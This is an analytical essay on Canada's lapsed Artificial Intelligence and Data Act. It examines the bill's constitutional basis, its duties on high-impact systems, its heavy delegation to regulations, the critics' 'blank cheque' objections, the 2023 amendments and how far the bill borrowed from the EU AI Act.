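# Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the failure of an EU-style transplant

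## Where the bill came from and what it was modelled on

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new consumer privacy act and an act setting up a privacy tribunal. AIDA would have required businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, but it left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. The bill never became law because it was still before a House of Commons committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which formally ended the session.

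The government said it had designed AIDA to align with the European Union's AI Act, among other models. Whether the bill was a failed attempt to import European law depends partly on things that have little to do with AI, beginning with what the Canadian Parliament has the power to legislate about.

### How a federal bill becomes law, and how far it can reach

A federal bill has to pass both the elected House of Commons and the appointed Senate. First reading is a formality at which the minister tables the text. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle and vote on it. A committee then hears witnesses and reviews the text clause by clause, making most of the detailed amendments, before the full house votes again at third reading. The other house repeats the process, and the Governor General gives Royal Assent. A bill has no legal effect until it has completed all these steps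 and come into force, as Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) point out in *Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's guide to the text. Bill C-27 passed second reading on 24 April 2023, according to *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, openparliament.ca's record of the bill and its debates, but it never came back from committee.

Many Canadian statutes set out only the outline of a scheme and leave the rest to regulations. Regulations bind people just as a statute does, but cabinet or a minister can make and change them without a new vote in Parliament. (Statutes usually give the larger powers to the "Governor in Council", the Governor General acting on cabinet's advice, which in practice means cabinet.) AIDA relied heavily on regulations. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and author of a critical study of the bill, *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), attributes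 its brevity largely to this reliance.

The constitution sets a tighter limit. The provinces hold the power over "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts, consumer sales and employment. Ottawa has no general power over business or technology. It can regulate employment in a few federal industries, such as banking and telecommunications, and it can make criminal law, but a statute on AI across the whole economy needs another constitutional basis. The drafters chose the federal power over trade and commerce and reflected that choice in clause 4, where the bill's first purpose was to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems". The second purpose, prohibiting conduct that may cause serious harm, points towards the criminal law power, but Scassa still concludes that trade remained the main basis of the scheme.

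On her reading, if an organisation ran for profit and had customers outside its home province, AIDA would presumably have covered its AI work in Canada, including design work that no customer ever sees. If an Ontario shop screens job applicants with purchased software, its dealings with them fall mainly under Ontario law, but AIDA could have applied to the software's maker if the maker sold across provincial borders. AIDA would not have covered systems that a provincial government built for its own use, or AI activity that never left one province. Some firms would have answered to both levels of government. A Quebec company selling high-impact systems elsewhere, for example, would have had to meet both Quebec's and the federal rules on anonymising data.

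Relying on the trade power also carried some legal risk. Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000 (PIPEDA), rests on the same power, and Quebec announced a constitutional challenge to that law in 2003 before dropping the case. In 2020 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the federal anti-spam law under the trade power. That ruling is a decent precedent for AIDA, but it doesn't settle how a court would have treated rules on a product's internal design.

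The EU's treaty, by contrast, lets it pass common rules for the internal market, and it has used that power to write an AI law that binds both public authorities and private firms in all member states. So a Canadian government could not have enacted all of the AI Act, even if it had wanted to copy it word for word.

### From the Digital Charter to Bill C-27

The bill's everyday title, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, refers to a document with no legal force. The Digital Charter is a list of ten principles, including control and consent over personal data, transparency, and strong enforcement with real penalties. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, released it in 2019 and had consulted on the subject between June and September 2018. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, count 30 roundtables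 with 580 participants and stress that these consultations took place four years before AI appeared in any federal bill. They were also held well before the EU had an AI law to imitate.

The government's first attempt to turn the Charter into law dealt only with privacy. Bill C-11, introduced on 17 November 2020, contained a consumer privacy act and a tribunal act, and it lapsed in August 2021 when Parliament dissolved for an election. Canada had a concrete reason to follow Europe on privacy. Since 2001 the European Commission has recognised PIPEDA as giving "adequate" protection, which allows companies to move personal data from the EU to Canada without extra safeguards. The Commission must periodically review that status against the EU's newer and stricter privacy regulation, and Canada could lose it if its privacy law fell behind. Charland and colleagues include a section on the coming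 review in their background to Bill C-27. The AI Act offers no equivalent status to foreign countries with similar laws, so this reason for following Europe applied to the privacy parts of Bill C-27 but not to AIDA.

After the election, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau sent each minister a mandate letter, a public list of what the minister is to deliver. In the letter to François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for ISED, Trudeau instructed him to introduce legislation "to advance the Digital Charter", strengthen consumer privacy and set clear rules for fair competition online (Office of the Prime Minister, 16 December 2021). In a separate item on artificial intelligence, he asked Champagne to advance the national AI strategy, along with standards and international coordination, in support of Canadian research and innovation, but he did not ask for an AI statute. Earlier that month,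 Champagne had called an amended version of the privacy bill his "top priority", according to The Logic's *What the new cabinet's mandate letters reveal about Ottawa's innovation agenda*.

Six months later, on 16 June 2022, he tabled Bill C-27. Two of its three acts were reworked versions of those in C-11, and the third was AIDA, which surprised many people who followed the field. The documents leading up to the bill were about privacy. The mandate letter is weak evidence of what was planned, however, since "legislation to advance the Digital Charter" could cover almost anything digital, and ministers do take on work that their letters omit.

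Champagne explained the addition when he opened the second-reading debate on 4 November 2022. He told the House that, after the 2020 bill, many people had urged the government to deal with the growing role of algorithms even where no personal information was involved. He spoke of AI's promise in medicine and its capacity for harm and prejudice, said that Canada would be among the first countries with a framework for responsible AI, and described a law that could "grow and evolve over time" through regulations. He gave domestic reasons and expressed some ambition to be early, as a minister recommending a bill would, so the speech does not rule out that officials consulted the European text. Within a month of the bill's tabling, Charland and colleagues at the Library of Parliament described the EU's risk-based proposal and observed that the Canadian government "appears to have chosen a risk-based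 approach" as well. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because there are many ways to regulate by risk.

### The European law

The European Commission proposed its AI regulation on 21 April 2021, fourteen months before AIDA. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, a structure the final Act keeps. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then made many changes, including adding a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The final text dates from June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year. Canada's drafters in 2022 could therefore have borrowed only from a draft that was still under negotiation.

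At the top level, the Act bans certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most AI systems are at the bottom level and face no new duties. The levels in between cover systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots that must not pass for people, and the "high-risk" systems that most of the Act is about.

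A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one; Annex I lists the relevant laws. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which names particular uses, such as filtering job applications, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The EU also leaves some content to its executive, because the Commission can amend the Annex III list, but legislators wrote the first version themselves, and the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months.

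Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. For some biometric systems and many regulated products, an outside body approved by a national authority must do it. Technical standards are supposed to make these broad requirements workable. A company that follows a "harmonised" European standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. National market surveillance authorities police the systems after sale, while the AI Office, a unit within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some systems on very large online platforms.

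Much of this machinery is late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, recounts how the Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 for the high-risk standards. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Several member states were also slow to set up their authorities. In response the EU amended the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The timetable as of December 2026 looks like this:

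| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI under Annex I product laws | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

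The European requirements for high-risk systems, the closest counterpart to AIDA's main duties, do not yet bind anyone, so nobody can say from experience how well the law AIDA supposedly copied works.

### What counts as a transplant

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that one legal system takes from another. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, popularized the term in *Legal Transplants* (1974), which argued that borrowing is the normal way law changes. For example, much of continental Europe adopted Roman private law centuries after Roman society had disappeared. Watson observed that lawmakers often know little about the place a rule comes from, and that the rule can still work well for them. If he is right, Canadian officials in 2022 could have borrowed successfully from the European text while knowing little about Europe.

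Pierre Legrand's reply, "The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'" (1997), argues that a rule consists of its words together with the meaning that a particular legal culture gives them. Another country can't import that meaning, so it gets at best "a meaningless form of words". "High-risk" in the EU's AI Act, for example, draws on decades of European product-safety law and on bodies that already test lifts and medical devices. Canadian judges and companies would have read similar words against a different background. Legrand and Watson disagree largely about what makes two rules the same. If the wording is enough, Watson is clearly right. Legrand is right if interpretation counts too, but then no borrowing succeeds anywhere and his test can't tell a good one from a bad one, so his warning about background is more useful than his conclusion.

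Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, asked which laws are hard to transfer from one country to another. In "On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law" (1974), he placed borrowed laws on a scale from a carburettor, which a mechanic can fit to another engine, to a kidney, which the new body may reject. He thought politics mattered most in modern conditions, meaning how a country distributes power between its institutions and what organised interests can do there. One of his cases was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed from American labour law and which British trade unions resisted. His questions fit AIDA rather well, because a federal AI law in Canada has to contend with provincial jurisdiction, a minister's control of the policy and lobbying by the industries it covers.

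In "The Transplant Effect" (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard used data from 49 countries to compare how effectively their legal institutions worked. They found that the way a country had received its law mattered more than which legal family the law came from. Countries that adapted foreign law to local conditions, or whose people already knew it, did better than countries where neither was true. The data concern whole legal orders, many of which arrived through colonisation or wholesale codification, so the finding does not apply directly to a single statute.

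AIDA is also an awkward case for most of this literature because no court ever interpreted it and no company ever had to comply with it. It can show what the drafters borrowed and what happened to the bill in Parliament, but not whether borrowed rules work in Canada.

European rules can also affect Canada without any Canadian law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. A company must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and if making separate versions for other markets costs too much, it follows those rules everywhere. A Toronto firm that sells hiring software in France will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for that product, whatever Parliament does. If it sells the identical product in Calgary, Canadian job applicants get some of the European protections, but no Canadian regulator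 or right to complain to one. Bradford distinguishes this market effect from a second one, in which foreign governments adopt EU-style laws, sometimes because their exporters, already bound by the European rules, want local competitors to bear the same costs. Only the second involves a transplant, and the first can weaken the case for one, since an exporter that already complies with EU rules may see a Canadian statute mainly as more paperwork.

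## How the duties on high-impact systems would have worked, and what was left to regulations

The amount of paperwork AIDA required of such an exporter would have depended on regulations that the government never wrote. The 2022 text contained seven duties, in sections 6 to 12, and gave the minister powers to enforce them. To see how they fitted together, suppose a Toronto company builds software that ranks job applicants and sells it to a retail chain with shops in several provinces.

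### Who and what the 2022 text covered

Part 1 of AIDA regulated businesses, and Part 2 created criminal offences. Neither applied to federal government institutions, or to any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment. Cabinet could exempt other federal or provincial bodies by regulation. A federal department that bought the ranking software would have had no duties under AIDA, though the vendor presumably would have.

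Most of the duties fell on whoever was "responsible" for an AI system. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the test in section 5: a person is responsible if, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, they design, develop or make available a system or manage its operation. The vendor designs, develops and makes available the system, and the retail chain manages its operation. It is arguable whether a chain's hiring is part of its interprovincial trade, but the government seems to have assumed that AIDA would cover a business in the chain's position. In March 2023 ISED published a non-binding explanation of its plans, the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (Government of Canada, 2023). In one of its examples, "Firm A" trains and sells a high-impact system, "Firm B" runs it for its own commercial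 purposes, and both have duties. The university researcher who published the underlying model has none, because publishing it is not a commercial activity and a model alone is not a complete AI system.

The bill's definitions were broad. An AI system was any technology that works at least partly autonomously, processes data related to human activities by machine learning "or another technique", and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer who published a long critique of the bill in January 2023, thought this would cover basic cruise control. "Harm" included injury to a person's body or mind, damage to their property and economic loss, with no minimum amount, so on Sookman's reading a robot vacuum cleaner that might break a flower pot posed a risk of harm. The only real limit was the term "high-impact", which applied to systems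 that met criteria to be set in future regulations.

Biased output was separate from harm and covered output that, without justification, treats a person adversely, directly or indirectly, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability. Output designed to reduce a group's disadvantages did not count. Suppose the ranking software marks applicants down for gaps in their work history. That would hurt women who have taken time out to raise children more than it hurts most men, so it could differentiate indirectly by sex. The vendor might reply that such gaps predict who will quit within a year. Section 36 let cabinet decide by regulation what counts as a justification, so the vendor could not tell from the 2022 text whether this one would be accepted. On a similar problem in lending, the companion document said that a lender could use income, which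 is relevant to credit even though it correlates with race and gender, but not if its system amplified the correlation or treated particular people unfairly on a prohibited ground.

### Seven duties and two firms

| Section | Vendor | Retail chain | What waited for a regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Anonymized data | Set measures for anonymizing and handling the old résumés it trains on | Do the same if it supplies anonymized hiring records of its own | What the measures must contain |
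| 7. Self-assessment | Assess whether the software is high-impact | Make its own assessment | The criteria and the method |
| 8. Risk mitigation | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | Same duty | Which measures are required |
| 9. Monitoring | Check that people follow the measures and that they work | Same duty | How to monitor |
| 10. Records | Record the measures in general terms, and the reasons for the section 7 assessment | Same duty | The details, and any extra records |
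| 11. Public description | Publish online how the software is meant to be used, its intended output and the mitigation measures | Publish how it actually uses the software, the actual output and the measures | Timing, manner and further content |
| 12. Notice of harm | Notify the minister as soon as feasible if use causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | Same duty | The meaning of "material harm" and the form of notice |

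Section 7 required everyone responsible for an AI system to assess whether it was high-impact, and sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 applied only if it was. A vendor that decided its software was not high-impact still had to record its reasons, and the minister could ask to see them. But no firm could have made the assessment until cabinet issued criteria.

Section 8 imposed the same broad duty to address bias on both firms, although the vendor can change the training data and the chain may never see it. The companion document proposed to divide the work through regulations. A developer might check its datasets for bias, test the system and document its limits, while the business running it would check that its own use respected those limits, monitor the output and intervene when needed. So if the vendor warned that it had trained the software only on shop-floor jobs and the chain used it to pick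 managers anyway, the chain would be at fault. This division is sensible, but the companion document had no legal force. Sookman objected that, as the bill was worded, every duty could fall on everyone in the supply chain.

The public description in section 11 would have helped a job applicant only a little. Neither firm would have had to tell her that software had ranked her, and, as Scassa points out, AIDA gave individuals no way to file a complaint. She could have gone to a human rights commission, but the Government of Canada acknowledged that people subject to AI bias may never learn of it. AIDA would have required firms to look for bias before anyone complained. It is less clear whether they would also have had to report bias they found later, since section 12 mentions material harm but not biased output. An applicant who loses a job to a biased ranking has arguably suffered an economic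 loss, but someone would still have had to decide whether that loss was "material".

### Orders, fines and crimes

The minister could demand a firm's general records without giving a reason (section 13). If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output, the minister could also demand the additional records that regulations required for that system (section 14). If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor had broken any of sections 6 to 12, or ignored a demand for records, the minister could require the vendor to conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor, at the vendor's expense (section 15). Cabinet still had to set auditors' qualifications. The minister could then order the vendor to fix anything the audit report raised (section 16), and could order either firm to publish information about its compliance,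 except confidential business information (section 18). Once the minister filed an order in the Federal Court, it could be enforced like an order of that court.

The strongest power was in section 17, which would have let the minister order a firm to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that created "a serious risk of imminent harm". In a blog post quoted by Sookman, Scassa noticed that this covers harm but not biased output, even though section 8 names both. A court might conclude that Parliament had left bias out on purpose. Sookman thinks the omission may have been deliberate, because human rights bodies can already order discrimination to stop. The gap matters less for hiring than for some other uses, because losing a job offer is also a financial harm, but the minister would have had to argue from lost income rather than discrimination.

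Breaking any of sections 6 to 12 was also an offence, as was obstructing the minister or an auditor or giving them false information. Under section 30, the maximum fine for a company convicted on indictment, the more serious of Canada's two criminal procedures, was the greater of C$10 million and 3% of its gross global revenue in the previous financial year. The percentage exceeded the fixed amount once revenue passed about C$333 million, so a vendor with revenue of C$200 million would have faced a maximum of C$10 million, and a chain with revenue of C$1 billion a maximum of C$30 million. The cap was highest relative to revenue for small firms. A start-up with revenue of C$5 million could in theory have been fined twice that amount. On summary conviction, the simpler procedure, the corresponding figures were C$5 million and 2%. A company could defend itself by showing that it had exercised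 due diligence.

Prosecution was meant for serious cases. For ordinary breaches, the bill provided for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial. Section 29 left almost the whole penalty scheme to cabinet. Regulations would have set out who could impose penalties, which breaches attracted them, whether each breach was minor, serious or very serious, how large the penalties would be and how appeals would work. A firm could not have faced both a penalty and a prosecution for the same act.

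The three crimes in Part 2 were much more complete. They applied to AI systems generally, high-impact or not:

- possessing or using personal information to build or use an AI system, knowing or believing that it came from an offence (section 38)
- making a system available without lawful excuse, knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about this, where it then did so (section 39)
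- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and to cause an individual substantial economic loss, where its use caused that loss (section 39)

Training the ranking software on résumés that the vendor knew came from a data breach would have been a crime under section 38. Selling software that turned out to favour men would normally not have been a crime under section 39, unless it caused serious psychological harm and the vendor had known of that risk or been reckless about it. Companies would have faced fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals up to five years less a day in prison. These offences needed no further regulations to define them, although cabinet would still have had to set the date they came into force.

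### What remained to be decided

Section 36 gave the Governor in Council the big questions: the criteria for "high-impact", the method of self-assessment, the measures for anonymization, mitigation and monitoring, the meaning of "material harm" and of "justification", and the auditors' qualifications. Section 37 let the minister settle the details of records, publication and notices. The companion document listed seven factors that the government meant to consider in deciding which systems were high-impact:

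1. evidence of risks to health and safety or human rights, from both intended use and unintended consequences
2. how severe the potential harms are
3. the scale of use
4. the nature of harms that have already happened
5. how far people are unable, for practical or legal reasons, to opt out
6. imbalances in economic or social circumstances, or the age of those affected
7. how well another law already regulates the risks

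Most of these factors favour classing the ranking software as high-impact. Applicants can hardly opt out, they have less power than the employer, and the government's own paper mentions a résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. The seventh factor counts against that classification, since federal and provincial human rights laws already prohibit discrimination in hiring. The paper gave the factors no weights, but it did name employment screening among the systems "of interest", along with certain biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale and systems critical to health and safety. A cautious vendor would have assumed that its product was covered. The maker of a scheduling tool that only affects who gets which shift would have had much less guidance.

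ISED planned to consult for six months after Royal Assent, draft regulations for twelve, consult on the draft for three and bring the first regulations into force over another three. As of March 2023, this 24-month schedule meant that AIDA would start to apply in 2025 at the earliest. Even then, ISED intended to focus at first on education and voluntary compliance. The bill lapsed in January 2025 "without producing a single enforceable rule", as Stevenson and da Mota write in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. Had it received Royal Assent that month instead, the same schedule would have run to about January 2027.

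### The "blank cheque" and the government's defence

The Green MP Elizabeth May told the Commons on 7 March 2023 that the definition of "high-impact" was a tautology, and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant (openparliament.ca). Michael Geist (2023), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained that nearly all the important work would be left to a regulatory process lasting years. The Government of Canada answered that regulations could identify the right systems more precisely than a statute, and that officials could update the regulations as the technology changed. The preamble to Bill C-27 called this an "agile" framework.

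Scassa thinks the government misunderstood "agile" regulation, which she says depends on a regulator that experiments, measures the results and adjusts, for example by letting firms test products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". A regulator can work this way under a detailed statute, and moving the rules into regulations does not by itself make it do so. She also warns that the government may never write the missing regulations. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law includes a right for individuals to sue, but twelve years later that part was still not in effect, which she attributes to regulations that nobody had drafted.

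The statute did not need to be this empty to be adaptable. Parliament can put a list in a statute and let cabinet amend it. Austin and colleagues show that the amendments the government sent to the committee in November 2023 did this, with a schedule of seven classes of use that cabinet could change by regulation. Adaptability is a good reason to leave technical measures to regulations, but a poor reason to leave out the criteria that decide who has any duties.

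Sookman's objection about Parliament is harder to answer. He accepts that Canadian courts allow very broad delegation, so his objection is mainly about democracy. Deciding whether to treat a chatbot or a content-recommendation system as high-impact involves choices about free expression, and he wants elected members to make them. In his view, a public comment period of perhaps 60 days does not replace parliamentary debate and committee study. He compares AIDA with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which also relies on regulations (over 35 when he wrote) but defines the "danger to human health or safety" they are supposed to address. AIDA's definition of harm had no such threshold.

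Sookman wrote two months before the companion document appeared. Its seven factors partly answer his complaint that nobody had any guidance, but they did not bind cabinet. *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023), a report for the public-interest law clinic CIPPIC, argues that the factors belonged in the act itself, because otherwise a small business would have had to read the act, the regulations and the companion document to find out whether the law applied to it.

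The government's best argument for leaving the definition to regulations was interoperability. In 2022 the EU was still negotiating its own list of high-risk uses, and a Canadian list written that June might have needed changing within two years. CIPPIC replies that a definition in the statute would itself have helped align the two laws. Both points can be right, since it was reasonable to wait for the final European list, but the bill could have included general criteria in the meantime. A list that cabinet could amend would have solved the timing problem anyway.

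Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau (2023) object both to the breadth of these powers and to who would hold them. In *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they argue that the minister would write the rules and also be "the de facto judge, jury and executioner". This somewhat overstates the minister's role. Cabinet as a whole would have made the most important regulations, although the minister's department would presumably have drafted them. Prosecutors independent of the minister would have decided whether to lay charges, and courts would have tried the cases. The phrase fits the minister's orders better, because the same person could have demanded the records, ordered the audit and imposed the remedy, and AIDA gave firms no express right of appeal.

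The AI and Data Commissioner would not have changed this. Section 33 would have let the minister designate a senior ISED official as commissioner and delegate any power except making regulations. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, reports to Parliament. ISED's job is also to attract investment and help Canadian industry grow, and Brandusescu and Sieber note that the bill was explicitly tied to economic development. Liauw and Krishnamurthy cite OECD guidance that governments should not give a regulator competing goals. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues wanted a commissioner independent of the government and a separate tribunal to administer penalties. In the hiring example, the department responsible for helping the vendor grow would also have decided whether to audit it, even though a finding of bias could have embarrassed both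 the vendor and the department.

The companion document defended this arrangement by arguing that, with AI changing quickly, enforcement decisions would shape policy, so policy and enforcement had to work closely together in the early years "under the direction of the Minister". It added that a commissioner with a statutory role would be separate from ISED's other activities. The argument has some merit, because a new regulator learns what its rules mean partly by applying them. Sookman also points out that federal ministries already regulate food, drugs and consumer products in a similar way. But an independent commissioner could also have learned from cases and advised ISED on policy, and a separate office does not remove the conflict if its head still answers to the minister for industry. The 2022 text set no date or condition for moving enforcement out of the department, so the "early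 years" could have lasted indefinitely.

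## What the bill took from the EU AI Act, and what it did not

The minister's control over enforcement did not come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which left most enforcement to authorities that each member state would choose. Other parts of AIDA do resemble the European law, but resemblance alone proves little, because Canada and the EU drew on the same international documents. The evidence of borrowing is weak for the June 2022 text and stronger for the amendments the government proposed in November 2023.

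### The 2022 text

In the companion document, the Government of Canada named the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and the voluntary risk management framework for companies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as models for AIDA's risk-based approach and definitions. The government came close to admitting that it had borrowed from them, but it did so nine months after the bill, when it wanted to reassure businesses. NIST did not publish the final version of its framework until January 2023, so AIDA's drafters could have seen only a draft in June 2022. The list is probably better evidence of how the government wanted people to see AIDA than of how officials wrote it.

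AIDA's definition of an AI system appears to draw first on the OECD's 2019 definition, which covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The EU's 2021 draft added "content" to those outputs, and so did AIDA. The Canadian drafters may have taken the addition from the EU draft, or they may have been thinking of software that writes. AIDA's restriction to data "related to human activities" appears in neither source.

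Other central parts of the bill were Canadian. The test for biased output came from the Canadian Human Rights Act, whereas the EU draft dealt with bias mainly as a problem in training data and never defined a discriminatory output. AIDA's maximum fines for companies match those in Canada's privacy bill of November 2020, which predates the EU proposal. The EU draft used different figures, with a top rate of 6%.

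The clearest sign of copying is in the companion document's factors for deciding which systems are high-impact. One factor covered systems from which "for practical or legal reasons it is not reasonably possible to opt-out". The same words appear in Article 7 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), among the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Canadian factors on existing harm, on social and economic imbalances and age, and on protection under other laws also have close counterparts in that article. Officials had therefore certainly read the European text by March 2023, but they put the borrowed wording in a document with no legal force.

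### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023, Champagne sent the industry committee a full set of amendments and a guide explaining them. They would have replaced all seven duties of the 2022 text. The new definition of a high-impact system depended on whether at least one intended use could reasonably fall within a schedule of seven classes:

1. employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
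2. decisions on whether to provide services to a person, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority
3. biometric information, when used to identify people (except to authenticate someone who consents) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating or ranking content on search engines, social media and similar platforms
5. health care and emergency services, except AI that counts as a medical device for humans
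6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them
7. helping police and other peace officers to enforce the law

Most of these classes match one of the eight areas in *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Three European areas have no separate class in Canada: critical infrastructure, education, and migration and border control. Canada's classes would still have covered some uses in these areas. A private college's admissions software arguably decides who receives a service, and customs officers are peace officers under the Criminal Code.

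The fourth class has no counterpart in the EU AI Act. The European Parliament proposed in June 2023 to treat the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act omitted them. Canada's companion document had already listed content recommendation among its systems of interest three months before the European proposal.

In the guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) compared the schedule with Canada's Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and Hazardous Products Act, and tied the first two classes to the Canadian Human Rights Act. It did not cite Europe to justify the schedule. Cabinet could have added, changed or deleted any class after considering four factors: the risk of adverse impacts on society and individuals, the severity and extent of those impacts, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already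 regulated the use adequately. The list no longer included the opt-out factor, which had used European wording.

The minister cited alignment with the EU's AI Act for three changes. The first changed when duties begin. The 2022 text regulated design and development themselves, while the new section 5.1 applied only to systems and models that a business made available, or systems it operated, in interprovincial or international trade. A company would no longer have to show compliance during research and development. The EU Act has a similar exclusion for work done before a system reaches the market.

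The second change would have treated a high-impact system as new if someone altered it in a way that could create different risks or weaken its safeguards. Whoever controlled the alteration would have been responsible for compliance. The EU has a comparable rule, but its definition of a "substantial modification" excludes changes the provider planned for in the original assessment. Canada's draft had no such exception, so routine retraining could have restarted the compliance process.

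The third was a written "accountability framework" covering staff roles, risk and data policies, training and the reporting of serious harm. The minister compared it with the quality management system that the EU Act requires. Unlike the EU requirement, the Canadian version bound the businesses that operate systems as well as those that supply them.

The guide also listed the new definition of an AI system under international alignment, but that definition was based on the OECD's revised one. Both AIDA and the final EU Act ended up describing a system that makes inferences to produce outputs.

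### Duties along the supply chain

The amendments replaced the "person responsible" with separate duties for model developers, system providers and operators. A developer supplying a model for a high-impact system would have had to set measures for its data, address the risk of biased output and prepare a "model card" describing the model. The system's provider would have had to assess the effects of intended and foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight and write a manual. An operator would have had to supervise the system, collect users' feedback and publish a description. This answered the complaint that the vendor and the shop chain in the hiring example carried the same duties.

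The structure looks much like the EU's division between providers and deployers, but the department attributed it to Canadian developers' fear of liability for what their customers did. The department may well have been following the EU too.

The bill's duty to report incidents was still narrower than the EU Act's. An operator would have had to stop a system and report to the Commissioner if the system had caused "serious harm", or if its safeguards were failing to prevent such harm. Biased output would not have triggered this duty. The EU Act defines a "serious incident" to include a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discriminatory hiring.

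General-purpose systems got their own rules, and the Canadian draft was stricter in one way. Before first release, the supplier of any AI system designed for many fields and purposes would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, test its safeguards and describe its limits in plain language. The supplier would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise AI-generated text, images, audio and video, unaided or with free software. A qualified third party would then have had to assess whether the supplier had met these requirements, a check the draft did not require for high-impact systems.

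The EU does roughly the reverse. It requires outside assessment for some high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. Developers of those models must mainly document them, publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright, with extra duties for the most capable models. The Canadian text set no threshold of size or capability, although regulations could have treated categories differently. EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act less than two weeks after Champagne's letter, so Canada could not have copied the final compromise on these models.

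The bill also required operators of AI of every kind to make sure that any system a person might mistake for a human promptly identified itself as AI. The EU has a similar rule for chatbots.

The AI and Data Commissioner would have gained powers to demand accountability frameworks, challenge a firm's view that its system was not high-impact, enter business premises, copy data and test systems. The minister could have requested an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The minister would have kept the power to order that a system be fixed or withdrawn. A new power to halt a system that could not comply with the Act would have covered bias that could not be corrected, which the original emergency power did not cover.

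The Commissioner was still an ISED official chosen by the minister, and a minister who designated nobody would exercise the Commissioner's powers. The motions also left gaps in the obstruction offence. In the merged text prepared by Austin and colleagues, it is still an offence for anyone carrying out a "regulated activity" to obstruct the minister, but the amendments deleted the definition of that term, and the offence does not mention the Commissioner. The committee could easily have fixed both.

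### The two laws side by side

The comparison below uses AIDA as the government proposed to amend it and the EU Act as amended in July 2026.

| | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An intended use falls within a scheduled class | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product that needs outside assessment; some narrow tasks exempt |
| List of uses | Seven broad classes | Specific uses in eight areas, plus product laws |
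| Who may change it | Cabinet, after considering four factors | The Commission, within the eight areas and for risks at least as great as those listed; Parliament or Council may object |
| Banned practices | None by type; three criminal offences | A list including social scoring and untargeted scraping of faces |
| Checks before marketing | Supplier's own assessment and tests; third party for general-purpose systems | Conformity assessment, by the provider or an outside body |
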